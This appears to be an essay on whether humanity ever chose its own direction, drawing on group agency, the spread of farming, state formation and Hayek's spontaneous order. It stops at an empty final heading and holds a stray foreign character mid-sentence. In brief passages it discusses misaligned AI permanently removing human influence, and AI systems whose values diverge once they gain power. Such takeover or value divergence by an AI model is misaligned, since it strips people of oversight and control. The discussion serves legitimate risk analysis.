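# Whether Humanity Ever Chose Its Own Direction Before Advanced AI

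## What it would mean for humanity to choose its direction

One fear about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is that it will take away humanity's ability to choose civilization's direction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes people who stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over where their civilization goes. The engineer Edward A. Lee (2021) writes in *Are We Losing Control?*, "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." Ben Garfinkel similarly argues in *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI* that nobody decided that farming should replace foraging, and that no generation gets to choose the future while competitive pressures stay strong. On this skeptical view, a direction set by AI systems would be no new loss of agency, because humanity never chose its direction in the first place.

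Whether humanity ever chose its direction depends largely on what "humanity" and "chose" mean. Lee calls it absurd to think that 7.8 billion people could collectively control anything, and if choosing requires such control, the skeptical reply easily succeeds. But people also say that humanity chose something in weaker senses, and for some of those the reply is much harder to defend.

### AI defaults

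An AI system can influence a society's course without disobeying anyone. When its instructions, the law, and common morality all leave a choice open, the system still has to do something, and whatever it does is its default.

*A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a chatbot that is asked whether a company should prioritize profit or employee well-being. Shared norms allow an owner to favor either or to seek a balance. To give a single answer, the chatbot has to weigh financial return, employee welfare and long-term sustainability, but the question doesn't specify the weights. Suppose a profit-first plan scores 8 on return and 3 on welfare, a staff-first plan scores 5 and 7, and the two are equally sustainable. With weights of 0.8 on return and 0.2 on welfare, the profit-first plan wins by 7.0 to 5.4. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the staff-first plan wins by 6.2 to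 5.0. The chatbot could also decline to rank the plans and ask what the company cares about. That avoids hidden weights, but it leaves the user without a decision and is also a default.

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) traces the values in such answers to training and companies' design decisions, and warns that users who take the output for neutral information may absorb those values without noticing. But the companies leave room for change. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to act, defines default behaviors as how Claude "behaves absent other instructions". Businesses that build on Claude can adjust these defaults within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust them further within the businesses' limits. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) likewise separates its top-level rules from defaults that users or developers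 can override, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the fixed rules as the smaller set. So a person who wants a different answer can often get one by asking, but the defaults still apply to everyone who doesn't ask and may push all of them the same way.

### Four senses of "humanity chose"

To say that humanity chose its direction can mean that people made a joint decision, or that many individuals each decided something and the direction was the sum of their decisions. It can also mean that the outcome tracks what people want, whatever produced it, or that people could have stopped or reversed the course but let it continue.

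A joint decision needs a group that can decide. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave an influential account of such groups in the book *Group Agency* (2011). *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) describes their account as requiring an agent to have states that represent the world (beliefs), states that motivate it (desires or preferences), and a capacity to process these and act on them. These conditions don't require a single brain, and List and Pettit argue that companies, trade unions, churches and governments can all meet them.

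Acting together is not enough for a group to choose its direction. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act jointly, but there is no fact about what the group would have done with a life raft or on a crumbling cliff, because nothing organizes them beyond this one rescue. A club or corporation, by contrast, has procedures for deciding what to do as circumstances change, which Pettit calls "a plan, as it were, for making plans". It also has a voice that members follow when they act in its name. That voice may belong to one person, like the single spokesperson in Thomas Hobbes's commonwealth, or members may construct it through a procedure.

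Majority voting alone does not reliably supply that voice. Pettit shows why with an example that can be adapted to three councillors considering a dam. A and B think the dam is safe, B and C think it is affordable, and only B thinks it is both. The council then holds by majority that the dam is safe, that it is affordable, and that it is not both safe and affordable. No agent can act on that set of beliefs. One remedy is to check each vote against the earlier ones and reconsider one when they conflict, but if nobody will change their vote, the group fails as an agent. A worldwide referendum on every great question would therefore not by itself make humanity a decision maker. Somebody would also have to reconcile the answers, and people would have to act on the result.

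Humanity has no such arrangement. In *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection*, Wringe finds it implausible that the world's population has either a corporate decision structure or a capacity for joint readiness to act, the conditions for collective agency under two rival accounts. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) draw on the study of control systems and similarly conclude that humanity has no defined locus of authority, no explicit objectives and no designed control loop.

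Chin and colleagues also supply the best counter-evidence. The United Nations set the Millennium and Sustainable Development Goals, arguably on humanity's behalf, and a large share of the world's governments agreed to the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. The ban on CFCs, the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer, had every part of a control loop. People detected the damage, decided collectively on a ban, and carried it out, and the ozone layer gradually began to recover. This comes close to a decision by the species, but governments made it, and they agreed only on how to handle one family of chemicals, not on a procedure for deciding where civilization should go. Chin and colleagues write both that humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat" and that its goals emerge from culture, markets and the competition of ideas. These statements are consistent only if being in the driver's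 seat means something weaker than deciding jointly.

Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, argues that even if every person on Earth decided the same thing, humanity would not have made a decision. Suppose each person resolves to halt climate change. Each has the final say over their own resolution, and humanity controls none of them. Saying "humanity decided" explains nothing more than saying "each human decided." One could stipulate that a two-thirds majority settles the matter, but that rule would be a group procedure, which humanity lacks.

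Usually people do not even decide the same thing. Collins describes a forest path that thousands of walkers have worn by taking the same route without coordinating. The walkers made the path, and none of them could have cleared it alone, yet it could form without anyone deciding that there should be one. Languages and prices arise similarly, and the economist Friedrich Hayek called such patterns spontaneous order.

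Patterns of this kind can still track what people want, rather than match it by coincidence, if the outcome would have been different had people wanted something else. The passage, for example, would have run elsewhere if the walkers had been heading for a different village. But individual decisions can also add up to something that many of the same people dislike. *The Choice Transition* (Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas, 2024), an essay on the forces that shape history, gives the example of factory farming, in which many separate preferences for meat, working through markets, created a system that many people find morally repugnant. It also matters whose wants count, and from what date. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* by Guive Assadi points out that competition can change what the competitors value, so a later generation may get exactly what it wants from a process that its ancestors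 would have stopped if they could.

People can have the power to stop or reverse a course that nobody chose. Collins holds that a group can have abilities even if it has no way of making decisions. Humanity can make the Earth uninhabitable, and can probably alleviate global warming, although it cannot decide to do either. Such abilities come in degrees, depending on how wide a range of circumstances the members' combined efforts would succeed in. East Germans were more able to bring down the Berlin Wall in 1989 than in 1969 if their combined efforts would have worked in a wider range of circumstances in 1989.

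The fear about AI is largely a fear of losing this power for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes two quantities that the skeptical reply tends to conflate. One is how much effective influence people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other is the probability that they avoid permanently losing that influence under a given hazard, where a loss is permanent if there is no realistic way to reverse it. Influence could be low today while the chance of keeping or regaining it is high, so proof that influence was always low would not refute the fear of permanent loss. Even Lee, who denies that anyone has control, adds that gentle nudging can redirect a supertanker.

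### Villages, states and the species

A village can choose in all four senses. Assadi retells an example from the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, faced overfishing, so they agreed to limit the number of licenses and divided the fishing area into numbered spots, far enough apart that boats did not interfere with each other. Each licensed fisher drew a lot for a starting spot and moved along by one every day, so that over the year everyone fished everywhere. The fishers monitored and enforced the scheme themselves. They had made a joint decision, each of them chose to follow it, and it produced the result they wanted. Since no outside power ran the scheme, they could presumably have amended or dropped it too.

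States can also make and repeal joint decisions, but those decisions may not match what their people want. Pettit counts states as group agents, and says that the members of a group agent must knowingly go along with it but need not do so voluntarily. Workers may join a corporation because they would otherwise starve, and subjects have obeyed kings under similar pressure. Pettit adds that if one person decides everything, the supposed group agent might really be an individual with many helpers.

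For most of recorded history, monarchs, small councils and priesthoods settled questions of war, law and official religion, and most of the people bound by those decisions had no say in them. Someone who claims that AI would end humanity's long habit of choosing its own direction therefore has to explain why decisions made by a few rulers count as humanity's. A skeptic has to explain why they don't, since the rulers chose deliberately, sometimes with lasting effects, even though nobody voted.

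Individual decisions have always combined to shape humanity's direction. Some of the results match what people want. Lee, for example, credits technology with feeding most of the world's population and lifting billions out of poverty. The CFC ban shows that people can sometimes reverse a global course once they see where it leads. But humanity has never had a standing way to decide jointly on its direction. The skeptical reply is right about that, but it is overstated if it means that humanity never had anything worth losing.

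### Assadi's test

Assadi offers a more exact standard, using the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition pushes the world onto a course that hardly anyone would have picked. The test compares the actual world with the course that the actors who were dominant before the competitive process began would have set, if they had been able to set one deliberately. If the world differs from that course persistently and significantly because of competition, nobody chose its direction.

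An evolutionary future is not necessarily bad under this definition. The definition applies to competition that grew out of uncoordinated actions and serves no one's purpose. A future can include other kinds of competition without being evolutionary. For example, firms may compete for customers and politicians for votes because somebody set up those contests for a purpose.

Humanity can also choose its direction through compromise. The outcome may leave every party short of what it hoped for, so long as it falls within the "bargaining range" of the dominant actors, roughly the set of deals that each of them prefers to no deal. A test that excluded compromise would be far too strict, since hardly any treaty or constitution gives any party everything it wanted.

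Assadi grants that choosing the future takes more than coordination. People would also need to know a great deal about the long-run effects of their actions, and Assadi leaves open whether they can. If all the world's powers agreed on a policy but misjudged its consequences, they would not have chosen what followed, at least not in any sense worth defending.

A weakness of the test is that it considers only the wishes of "dominant actors", while the definition refers to a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Under the test, a world that a dozen rulers chose against everyone else's wishes is not an evolutionary future. Assadi accepts something close to this. He写 of "choice (by leaders)" and allows that humanity would have chosen its future if some group of humans decided what goals to give the AI systems that ran it. The test is therefore good at detecting whether competition overrode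 choice, but it does not identify who made the choice.

### What steering requires

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas call it deliberate steering when someone works to bring about large-scale, long-run outcomes that they foresaw and wanted. They argue that such steering can become the main influence on the future only if a sufficiently powerful agent or coalition has the foresight to understand and shape new forces as they emerge, preferences that give real weight to the long run, and the ability to coordinate on what it thinks good. They judge that the world now has some of each, but far too little.

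Any one shortfall can be enough. For example, two states can each either race to build a new weapon or hold back. Each cell gives the first state's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second state holds back | Second state races |
|---|---|---|
| **First state holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First state races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the second state holds back, the first gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the second state races, the first gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. The first state therefore does better by racing, whatever the second does. The same reasoning applies to the second state, so both race and each gets 2, when each could have gotten 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

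Both states can foresee the result from the table, and both care about it. They lack only coordination. Each chose to race, but they made no joint decision, and the result does not reflect what either wanted. Each can still stop, though it would lose a point by stopping alone. The outcome also fails Assadi's test, because two states able to set the course together would not have picked 2 each. They could have picked something other than 3 each. A treaty worth 3.4 to one and 2.3 to the other would annoy the weaker party, but both would prefer it to the race, and it would count as chosen.

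A promise to hold back doesn't change the payoffs in the table, so a state that trusts the other's promise still gains a point by breaking its own. Assadi calls this a commitment problem. National governments solve it for businesses by enforcing contracts, and the fishers of Alanya solved it by watching one another, but nobody can currently extract binding commitments from sovereign states. Racing beats holding back by 1 point whatever the other side does, so a penalty for racing would make holding back the better choice for both states if it were certain and greater than 1.

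The example also depends on its numbers. Suppose a lone racer gets 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because the weapon is less useful than its promoters say. A state that expects the other to hold back then does better by also holding back, since it gets 3 instead of 2.5, and only a state that expects the other to race has reason to race. Trust would be enough to prevent a race, without any penalty. Chin and colleagues treat the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, but they warn that the supposed race in AI may be more rhetoric than reality. A government that wrongly believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma will race when it doesn't need to.

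## The case that nobody ever chose

The skeptical reply relies on the largest changes in history. Unlike two governments in an arms race, most people who lived through these changes could not see where they led. Garfinkel lists several from the past ten thousand years. Nobody decided that states would become more complex, that slavery would become common, that disease would spread, or that social hierarchies and gender divisions would become stricter. Nobody seems to have chosen the modern world either, or even really understood the transition to it.

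### The argument in steps

Combined with Lee's remark that people can't lose what they don't have, the argument runs as follows:

1. A generation controls humanity's future only if it gets to choose the main features of the world that follows.
2. Nobody chose the main features of the worlds that farming and industry produced.
3. Competition and random drift shaped those worlds instead, and no generation can choose the future while either force stays strong.
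4. At least one of them has stayed strong up to now.
5. So humanity has never controlled its future.
6. Nobody can lose what they never had.
7. So if AI systems set humanity's direction, humanity does not lose control of its future.

Garfinkel argues for roughly the first five steps, then departs from the argument. He concludes that "losing control of our future" is an ambiguous description of what people fear and offers three clearer ones. If AI goes badly, even the most powerful people may have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them. Future people may be unusually dissatisfied with their world. Or humanity may miss a rare opportunity to take control of its future by coordinating and making some things permanent.

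None of the three requires that humanity had control before. Garfinkel illustrates the first with the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in a simulated world. Its characters may have only slightly less control over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had twenty thousand years ago, but they have far less control over their own lives.

All three could also happen while AI systems behave roughly as their users intend. Garfinkel compares a missed opportunity to coordinate on AI with the failure of the Baruch Plan, a proposal for international control of nuclear weapons. The plan failed much more because of politics than because of the bomb's design. Someone who accepts this comparison has reason to put relatively more effort into coordination and to doubt that obedient AI would give humanity control.

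In the discussion below the note, Garfinkel distinguishes whether the outcome will be worse from whether people will have less freedom to choose it, two questions that people conflate when they talk about "control". The skeptical reply addresses only the second question. He thinks the AI transition could turn out much worse by present-day values than the rise of farming did by the values of hunter-gatherers. That could be true even if people today are no less free to choose than hunter-gatherers were.

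### How farming spread without a decision

The rise of farming is the skeptic's best case, because it changed nearly everything about how people lived and could have happened without anyone deciding on it. Assadi gives a simple account of how, as a plausible reading of the evidence. Farming yields more food from a given piece of land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support larger populations. As populations grew, farmers and foragers fought over land, and the farmers tended to win because there were more of them. The defeated foragers moved away, died, or took up farming. After thousands of years of this, nearly all of the world's people were farmers.

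The advantage need not be large. Suppose farmers are 1% of a region's population, and their numbers grow 0.1% a year faster than their neighbors'. The ratio of farmers to other people starts at 1/99 and grows by a factor of 1.001 each year, so after *t* years it is (1/99) × 1.001^*t*. Farmers are half the population when the ratio reaches 1, at *t* = ln 99 / ln 1.001, or about 4,600 years.

| Years since the start | Farmers' share of the population |
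|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 2.7% |
| 2,000 | 6.9% |
| 3,000 | 17% |
| 4,000 | 36% |
| 4,600 | 50% |
| 6,000 | 80% |
| 9,200 | 99% |

Hardly anyone living through this change would notice it. If a farming district and a foraging district each start with 1,000 people and the foragers' numbers stay level, the farmers have about 1,025 after one 25-year generation. Yet the whole change from 1% to 99% fits within the ten thousand years that Garfinkel discusses.

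Farming would have spread even if most bands had refused it. Imagine ten bands of equal size, nine of which discuss farming and reject it. The tenth farms and grows 0.1% a year faster than the rest. It starts with one person for every nine in the other bands, so it makes up half the total population after ln 9 / ln 1.001, or about 2,200 years. The nine bands made a real choice about their own lives, but it had little effect on how most people would eventually live. To change that, they would have needed a way to keep the tenth band, and any other band that might take up farming later, from doing so. As Assadi points out, Stone Age people had no means of coordinating on that scale.

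Both calculations assume that the advantage stays constant for thousands of years and that nobody switches between foraging and farming. Foragers who copied the farmers would speed the change up, and a run of bad harvests would slow it down. The calculations also don't show that anyone disliked the result. The numbers would be the same if every forager had wanted to farm, and the outcome would then have matched people's wishes even though they never decided on it jointly. So the skeptic also needs evidence that farming was bad for many of the people who ended up doing it.

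### What the skeletons show

Some of that evidence comes from skeletons. Malnutrition and disease in childhood can stunt growth, so adult height roughly indicates how well people lived when they were young. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites a systematic review that found declining height in 14 analyses, among populations from Europe, Africa, the Middle East, Asia and the Americas. The decline was especially steep in South Asia, where *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians* reports a marked shortening of the long bones after people began producing food. This is similar to an earlier estimate that men there became about 9 centimeters shorter. The data are too uneven to compare South Asia exactly with other regions.

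*Evolution of Lactase Persistence* gives two main explanations for the decline in height. Early farmers faced a greater risk of famine than hunter-gatherers and got a narrower range of nutrients and less animal protein. They also lived in permanent settlements, which exposed them to more infections. Signs of bone disease became more common as height declined.

Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016) studied 407 adult skeletons from foraging and farming populations in Central and Southeast Europe. In *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, they describe impaired growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery, or about 240 generations.

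The pattern has exceptions. In some places height rose slightly before falling over the long term, and in others it stayed level or increased. Some of these exceptions involve wet-rice farming, which demands heavy labor but gives high yields. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* describes a "mosaic" of changes and notes a growing body of research finding that foragers and farmers in many regions differed less in body size, diet and infectious disease than earlier work suggested.

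Skeletons also show how healthy people were but not what they wanted, and a family might have accepted a poorer diet in return for a store of grain or a permanent home. But the same research associates farming with a population boom as well as worse health. That combination fits the view that farming spread because it raised numbers better than the view that it spread because it improved individual lives. The biologist and historian Jared Diamond called the transition "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, since no one chose it.

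People also took up farming in many places. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* reports that people independently domesticated plants and animals in about a dozen regions of the Old and New Worlds after the climate stabilized at the end of the last Ice Age. Cities later developed in many of these regions, and wealth inequality grew in most societies as they relied more on producing food. With so many independent beginnings, it is hard to believe that a different decision by any one group could have prevented these changes.

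### What made states grow

Farming made large societies possible, but it doesn't by itself explain why states came to dominate the world. Scholars have proposed many explanations, which Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues tested against each other in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022). They used Seshat, a databank covering 373 societies from 35 areas in ten world regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. In each region the team included at least one area where complex societies arose early, one where they arose late, and one in between.

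The team measured complexity in three ways: a society's size, the number of levels in its hierarchies, and how specialized its government was. They then checked which conditions in one century predicted complexity in the next. For size, a simplified version of the equation is:

size next century = *a* + *b* × size now + *c* × military technology now + *d* × farm yield now + …

The *b* term accounts for the tendency of large societies to stay large. If *c* is reliably above zero even with that term included, then better military technology tended to come before growth rather than just accompany it. Turchin and colleagues had 17 candidate factors, each of which could be in or out of the equation, giving 2^17, or 131,072, combinations. They compared these using a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with extra factors.

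| Explanation | Factors tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Farming produced the surplus that states need | Yield per hectare; years since farming began | Predicted all three measures |
| War eliminated poorly organized societies | Military technology; spread of iron and cavalry | Predicted all three measures; iron and cavalry had the strongest support |
| States solved practical problems | Public works, irrigation, markets, money, record-keeping, largest settlement, population, territory | Weak or inconsistent |
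| Elites built states to protect their position | Class divisions, levels of hierarchy, reliance on grain, human sacrifice | Weak or inconsistent |
| Belief in punishing gods held large groups together | Belief in moralizing supernatural punishment | Weak or inconsistent |

This result supports the skeptic's third premise. According to the war explanation, societies with large populations and effective central institutions survived, while others disappeared or fell behind. Rulers may have wanted stronger states, but their neighbors had to strengthen their own states in response.

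The evidence has limits. Military technology is a proxy for the intensity of war, on the reasoning that people buy expensive armor and defenses when their neighbors threaten them. Where Turchin and colleagues could check, the correlation between the two was above 0.9. Iron is harder to interpret, because it made better plows as well as better swords. The iron and cavalry measure also mattered mainly in Eurasia. And one thing can regularly precede another without causing it.

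According to Big Think, Turchin has said that most archaeologists oppose the warfare theory, which he attributes to dislike of the idea that war could have positive effects. Agreement among quantitative studies should not count for too much. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* found eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, six of which use the Seshat databank, so most of them could share any systematic error in it.

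Other researchers are testing rival explanations with different data. *State formation across cultures and the role of grain* examines whether states depended on intensive farming, or on cereals that officials could tax and writing they could use to record the taxes. A state that grew through taxation would owe more to the aims of particular rulers, though none of them may have been trying to create a world of states.

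None of the 17 factors measures deliberate planning, which is a more important limit for the skeptic. Suppose a king designs a new system of provincial government, it works, and the kingdom conquers its neighbors. The data would record better military technology followed by a more complex state, but not whether the king had foreseen the result. The study therefore gives good evidence about which conditions favored large states, but it can't show that nobody designed those states.

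### Whether early peoples knew what they were doing

In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argue that early peoples experimented knowingly with farming and politics, and that their history did not simply happen to them. Some groups cultivated plants for long periods without coming to depend on them. Some changed their political arrangements with the seasons, so they knew there was more than one way to organize a society.

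In the blog post *Babylonian Banter* (2026), a physicist accuses the book of gross simplification and describes its authors and fans as "allergic to suggestions of determinism". The physicist says those fans like to think that people could just as well have designed an egalitarian, peaceful and clean technological society. But someone can believe that early farmers knew what they were doing without believing that every imaginable society was open to them.

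*The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that societies have often become smaller and simpler as well as larger and more complex. Some shrank because they failed to develop institutions that could control a larger area, or failed to adapt when conditions changed. Some may have grown and collapsed several times, trying new rules until they found ones that worked. Still, complexity increased more often than it decreased, which is consistent with a persistent force pushing societies toward greater complexity.

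On this evidence, Graeber and Wengrow can be right about the experiments while the skeptic is right about the long-run result. People deliberately tried many arrangements, and competition influenced which of them lasted and spread. In the example of the ten imaginary bands, all ten can think carefully about farming, and the region can still fill with farmers, an outcome nine of them did not want. But the deliberate experiments refute a stronger skeptical claim, that people never made meaningful choices about how their own societies would work.

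Some choices have also lasted. Garfinkel acknowledges that groups such as the early Christians sometimes have a fairly lasting influence, and that Europe has been mostly Christian and the Middle East mostly Muslim for more than a thousand years. A commenter on the note adds that vegetarianism has long been much more common in India than in China, including southern China, where the climate and crops are more similar. Garfinkel calls this a good example, but thinks technology and economics matter more over long enough periods. He guesses, intuitively, that without technological and economic change, the average society of 1000 CE would have differed less than half as much from the average society of 10,000 BCE. Even if he is right, culture could still have had a large effect.

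The fourth premise, that competition or drift is still strong, is also less certain for recent centuries than for the Stone Age. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and more of it could make their economies more competitive. Most people now live well above subsistence, so societies can keep some practices that don't help them compete. Technology also changes too quickly for competition to select the practices that suit it. With a growth advantage of 0.1% a year, a practice that starts at 1% of the population would reach only 1.05% after 50 years, and by then a new technology might make a different practice more competitive.

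However, weak competition does not mean that anyone is choosing. Countries may restrict nuclear power because they thought about it, or because they copied one another. Assadi sees both "unconstrained choice and blind imitation" in the present, and warns that competition could become as strong as it once was if income per person stops growing or technological change slows.

### Whether AI would make values drift further

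Competition can change what people value as well as how they live, and some people fear that AI will make values drift further from today's. The economist Robin Hanson, in a passage quoted in the discussion of Garfinkel's note, denies that AI is a special cause of this drift. He expects machines to outcompete humans for jobs, but argues that human culture is already flexible enough to produce a very wide range of values, with no obvious limit. He expects genetic engineering to widen that range. "Ems", his term for working copies of human brains run on computers, may widen it too, since their owners or the ems themselves could modify them directly. Other kinds of AI could in principle have any values, but in the shorter run Hanson expects them to take on roles that humans once held, or roles close to humans.

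Hanson allows that AI may speed change up, and that faster change can matter to people who care more about the next few centuries than the distant future. Suppose societies lose half of what they share with today's values every 1,000 years, and AI shortens that to 100 years. For someone who cares about the next 200 years, the expected loss by the end of that period rises from 13% to 75%. Someone who cares only about next year expects to lose less than 1% either way, and someone who cares equally about all future time expects to lose nearly everything eventually in both cases. Hanson answers that people who discount the future for altruistic reasons should do so according to how much the world changes, not how many years pass. On that view, the person with the 200-year horizon should shorten it when change speeds up, and has no special reason to worry about AI. But that person may care about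 the people born in the next 200 years, and faster technological change doesn't alter when those people are born.

Garfinkel agrees that changing values are nothing new but disagrees about how much they can change. He thinks human biology creates at least very strong biases toward certain values, and that AI systems need not share those biases. AI is therefore a natural focus for anyone who fears that future decision-makers will have very different and bad values. A commenter makes the related point that human values today do not look very different, on an absolute scale, from those of 150,000 years ago.

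Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a book on AI risk that superhuman AI would kill everyone, give a further reason for doubt. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) paraphrases them as saying that knowing how evolution or training produced a mind tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances. If that is right, an AI system that behaves well in a human job might want something very different once it has more power. Hanson's argument depends on AI values staying fairly close to human ones for at least a while, and the long history of human drift can't establish that because it covers only humans.

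### Whether there is nothing to lose

Even if every historical premise is true and AI would take away no control over humanity's long-run direction, people would still have something to lose. They have some influence today over where they live, whom they marry and how their governments treat them, and they could lose all of it.

The rise of farming, the skeptic's best example, illustrates this. The foragers whom farmers displaced had no control over humanity's direction, and they lost their land and sometimes their lives. Many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the foragers before them. If AI resembles farming as a change that nobody chooses, that is a reason to worry about it. Most people today would not want to go back to foraging, and a skeptic might take this as evidence that the change turned out well. But those people are descendants of the ones who came through it, and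 in Central and Southeast Europe growth took thousands of years to recover.

*robin hanson and i talk about ai risk* mocks a similar inference, that because people can't guarantee future humans will share their values, they should accept being murdered by AI systems within the next decade. Earlier humans didn't endorse the drift away from their values either. But precedent doesn't make a harm acceptable, and a slow change over many generations is very different from a sudden killing.

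People can also lose a power they have never used. A teenager loses something if the government abolishes elections the year before they turn 18. A commenter on Garfinkel's note applies this to humanity, arguing that even if it has never controlled its future, it may have the potential to do so, and misaligned AI could destroy that potential.

Garfinkel adds that missing an opportunity to choose the future is bad only if the people choosing would have picked something better than what happened anyway. Many people who worry about AI would overlook this condition.

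## The case for an order that no one directs

Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) doubted that a whole society could do better if someone chose its direction. He argued that an order no one directs can draw on knowledge that no director could have. If he was right, humanity has done well partly because no one directed it.

### Orders that nobody designed

Hayek took up an idea from the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson, who wrote in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* that nations "stumble upon establishments" that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". The first person to claim a field and leave it to heirs didn't realize that doing so laid the foundation of civil law. For the same reason, Ferguson distrusted stories about founders such as Romulus, and suspected that later generations credited them with practices their people already had.

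Ferguson did not think such results were always good. He wrote that the first person to follow a leader set an example of "permanent subordination" that greedy and arrogant people would exploit. So a defense of undirected order must show more than that nobody designed it.

Hayek contrasted spontaneous orders with made orders. The Cosmos Institute's *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI* explains the difference with two Greek words, *taxis* for an order that someone imposes and *cosmos* for one that emerges from many people's interactions. Armies and firms are made orders, while languages and the economy in which firms trade are spontaneous. Econlib distinguishes the two by whether a coordinator settles the outcome. A committee's compromise may be one that no member wanted, but it is still a made order because the members reached it through an agreed procedure.

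Spontaneous orders can still depend on rules. Hayek wanted these to be general rules, which apply to everyone alike, rather than commands, which direct particular people toward the commander's goals. Under traffic law, all drivers keep to the same side of the road, but each chooses their own destination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* compares a government that rules this way to a referee. An umpire who had to make sure the good team won would no longer be running a game of baseball.

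### Knowledge that no planner has

Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) argues that nobody knows every resource and every preference in an economy. A planner who did could work out the best use of the resources by logic alone. Experts may have the best scientific knowledge, but much of what an economy needs is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper, for example, may earn a living by knowing which steamers would otherwise sail half empty. Statistics leave such things out because they lump together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may matter to a decision. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot has to make such decisions.

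That person, however, knows little about the rest of the economy. Hayek's answer was the price system, which he illustrated with tin. Suppose tin becomes scarcer because someone finds a new use for it or a source of supply disappears. The people who use tin don't need to know which. They see a higher price and use less. Some switch to substitutes, which raises the price of those, so the people who use them economize too.

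To see what the price does, suppose three firms buy tin in ten-ton lots. Each fills its most valuable uses first, so each further lot is worth less to it.

| Firm | Value of first, second and third lot | Lots bought at $20,000 | Lots bought at $28,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannery | $50,000, $45,000, $40,000 | 3 | 3 |
| Solder maker | $48,000, $36,000, $26,000 | 3 | 2 |
| Toy maker | $30,000, $24,000, $22,000 | 3 | 1 |

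At $20,000 a lot, the firms buy nine lots of tin. Then a mine closes and only six are available. If the price rises to $28,000, the firms want exactly six, which are worth $249,000 to them in total. An official who instead cut every firm to two lots would leave them with tin worth $233,000. The official could match the market by using all nine values in the table, but only the firms know them. Each firm also has a reason to exaggerate its values, which change whenever a firm finds a substitute.

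### Competition as a way of finding things out

In the tin example, the firms already know what tin is worth to them. In a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), Hayek argued that competition also reveals facts that nobody knew. Holding a race would be absurd if everyone knew who would win, and businesses likewise compete because no one knows in advance which products and methods are best. The results are therefore unpredictable and mostly differ from anything anyone could have aimed for. Competition must also disappoint some people, because others can learn from a firm's wrong guess only if the firm loses customers.

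Having many competitors helps because they try more things. Suppose a ministry tries one new way of running a factory, which has a 10% chance of beating the current one. If twenty firms each try a different way with the same chance of success, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, and the others can then copy it. A ministry could run twenty trials too, but it would probably pick the ones that looked sensible to its own officials.

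Hayek conceded that nobody can measure how well competition discovers facts in the cases that matter, because measuring this would require already knowing those facts. People can check only whether societies that rely on competition find out more than others do, and he thought history clearly showed that they do. An IMF article (2025) contrasts Silicon Valley, where inventors moved between start-ups that ran many experiments at once, with Zelenograd, a Soviet center of innovation where officials in Moscow controlled the work. Progress in Zelenograd suffered even though there was no shortage of scientific talent. The comparison supports Hayek but does not settle the question, because the two countries differed in many other ways.

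### Sharing an order without sharing goals

In an organization, as Hayek used the word, everyone serves one ranking of goals, whereas people in a market don't need to share one. The chatbot could not rank profit against staff welfare without choosing weights. In a market, one owner can put profit first and another can put staff first, and each finds out whether workers and customers stay. A monastery and a casino can buy electricity from the same company without approving of each other. Hayek thought the most that people could jointly aim for was an order that gives any randomly chosen person a good chance of pursuing their own goals.

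Hayek acknowledged that a market does not ensure that the goals most people consider important come first. The values in the tin table are what firms will pay, which depends partly on how rich their customers are. If the toy maker sold to millionaires and the cannery sold to the poor, more of the tin might go into toys. So a market does weigh people's goals against each other, but it gives more weight to the goals of richer people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hayek accepted, at least in principle, a minimum income or some other safety net.

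### What Hayek adds to the skeptical reply

The skeptic claims that humanity never controlled its direction. A Hayekian can add that such control would have been harmful, because whoever held it would have known too little and would have had to impose one ranking of goals on people who disagreed.

But this argument doesn't fit the skeptic's best historical cases well. Hayek's case for markets is about people who trade by consent under common rules. Farming and large states spread partly through violence, and foragers whom farmers drove off the land moved because they were forced to, not because of prices.

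Hayek thought that people still make choices in an order that no one directs. He described competition as "decentralized planning by many separate persons", each of whom decides how to use their own knowledge. A Hayekian would consider these individual choices worth protecting, rather than a choice by humanity as a whole.

### Objections and Hayek's answers

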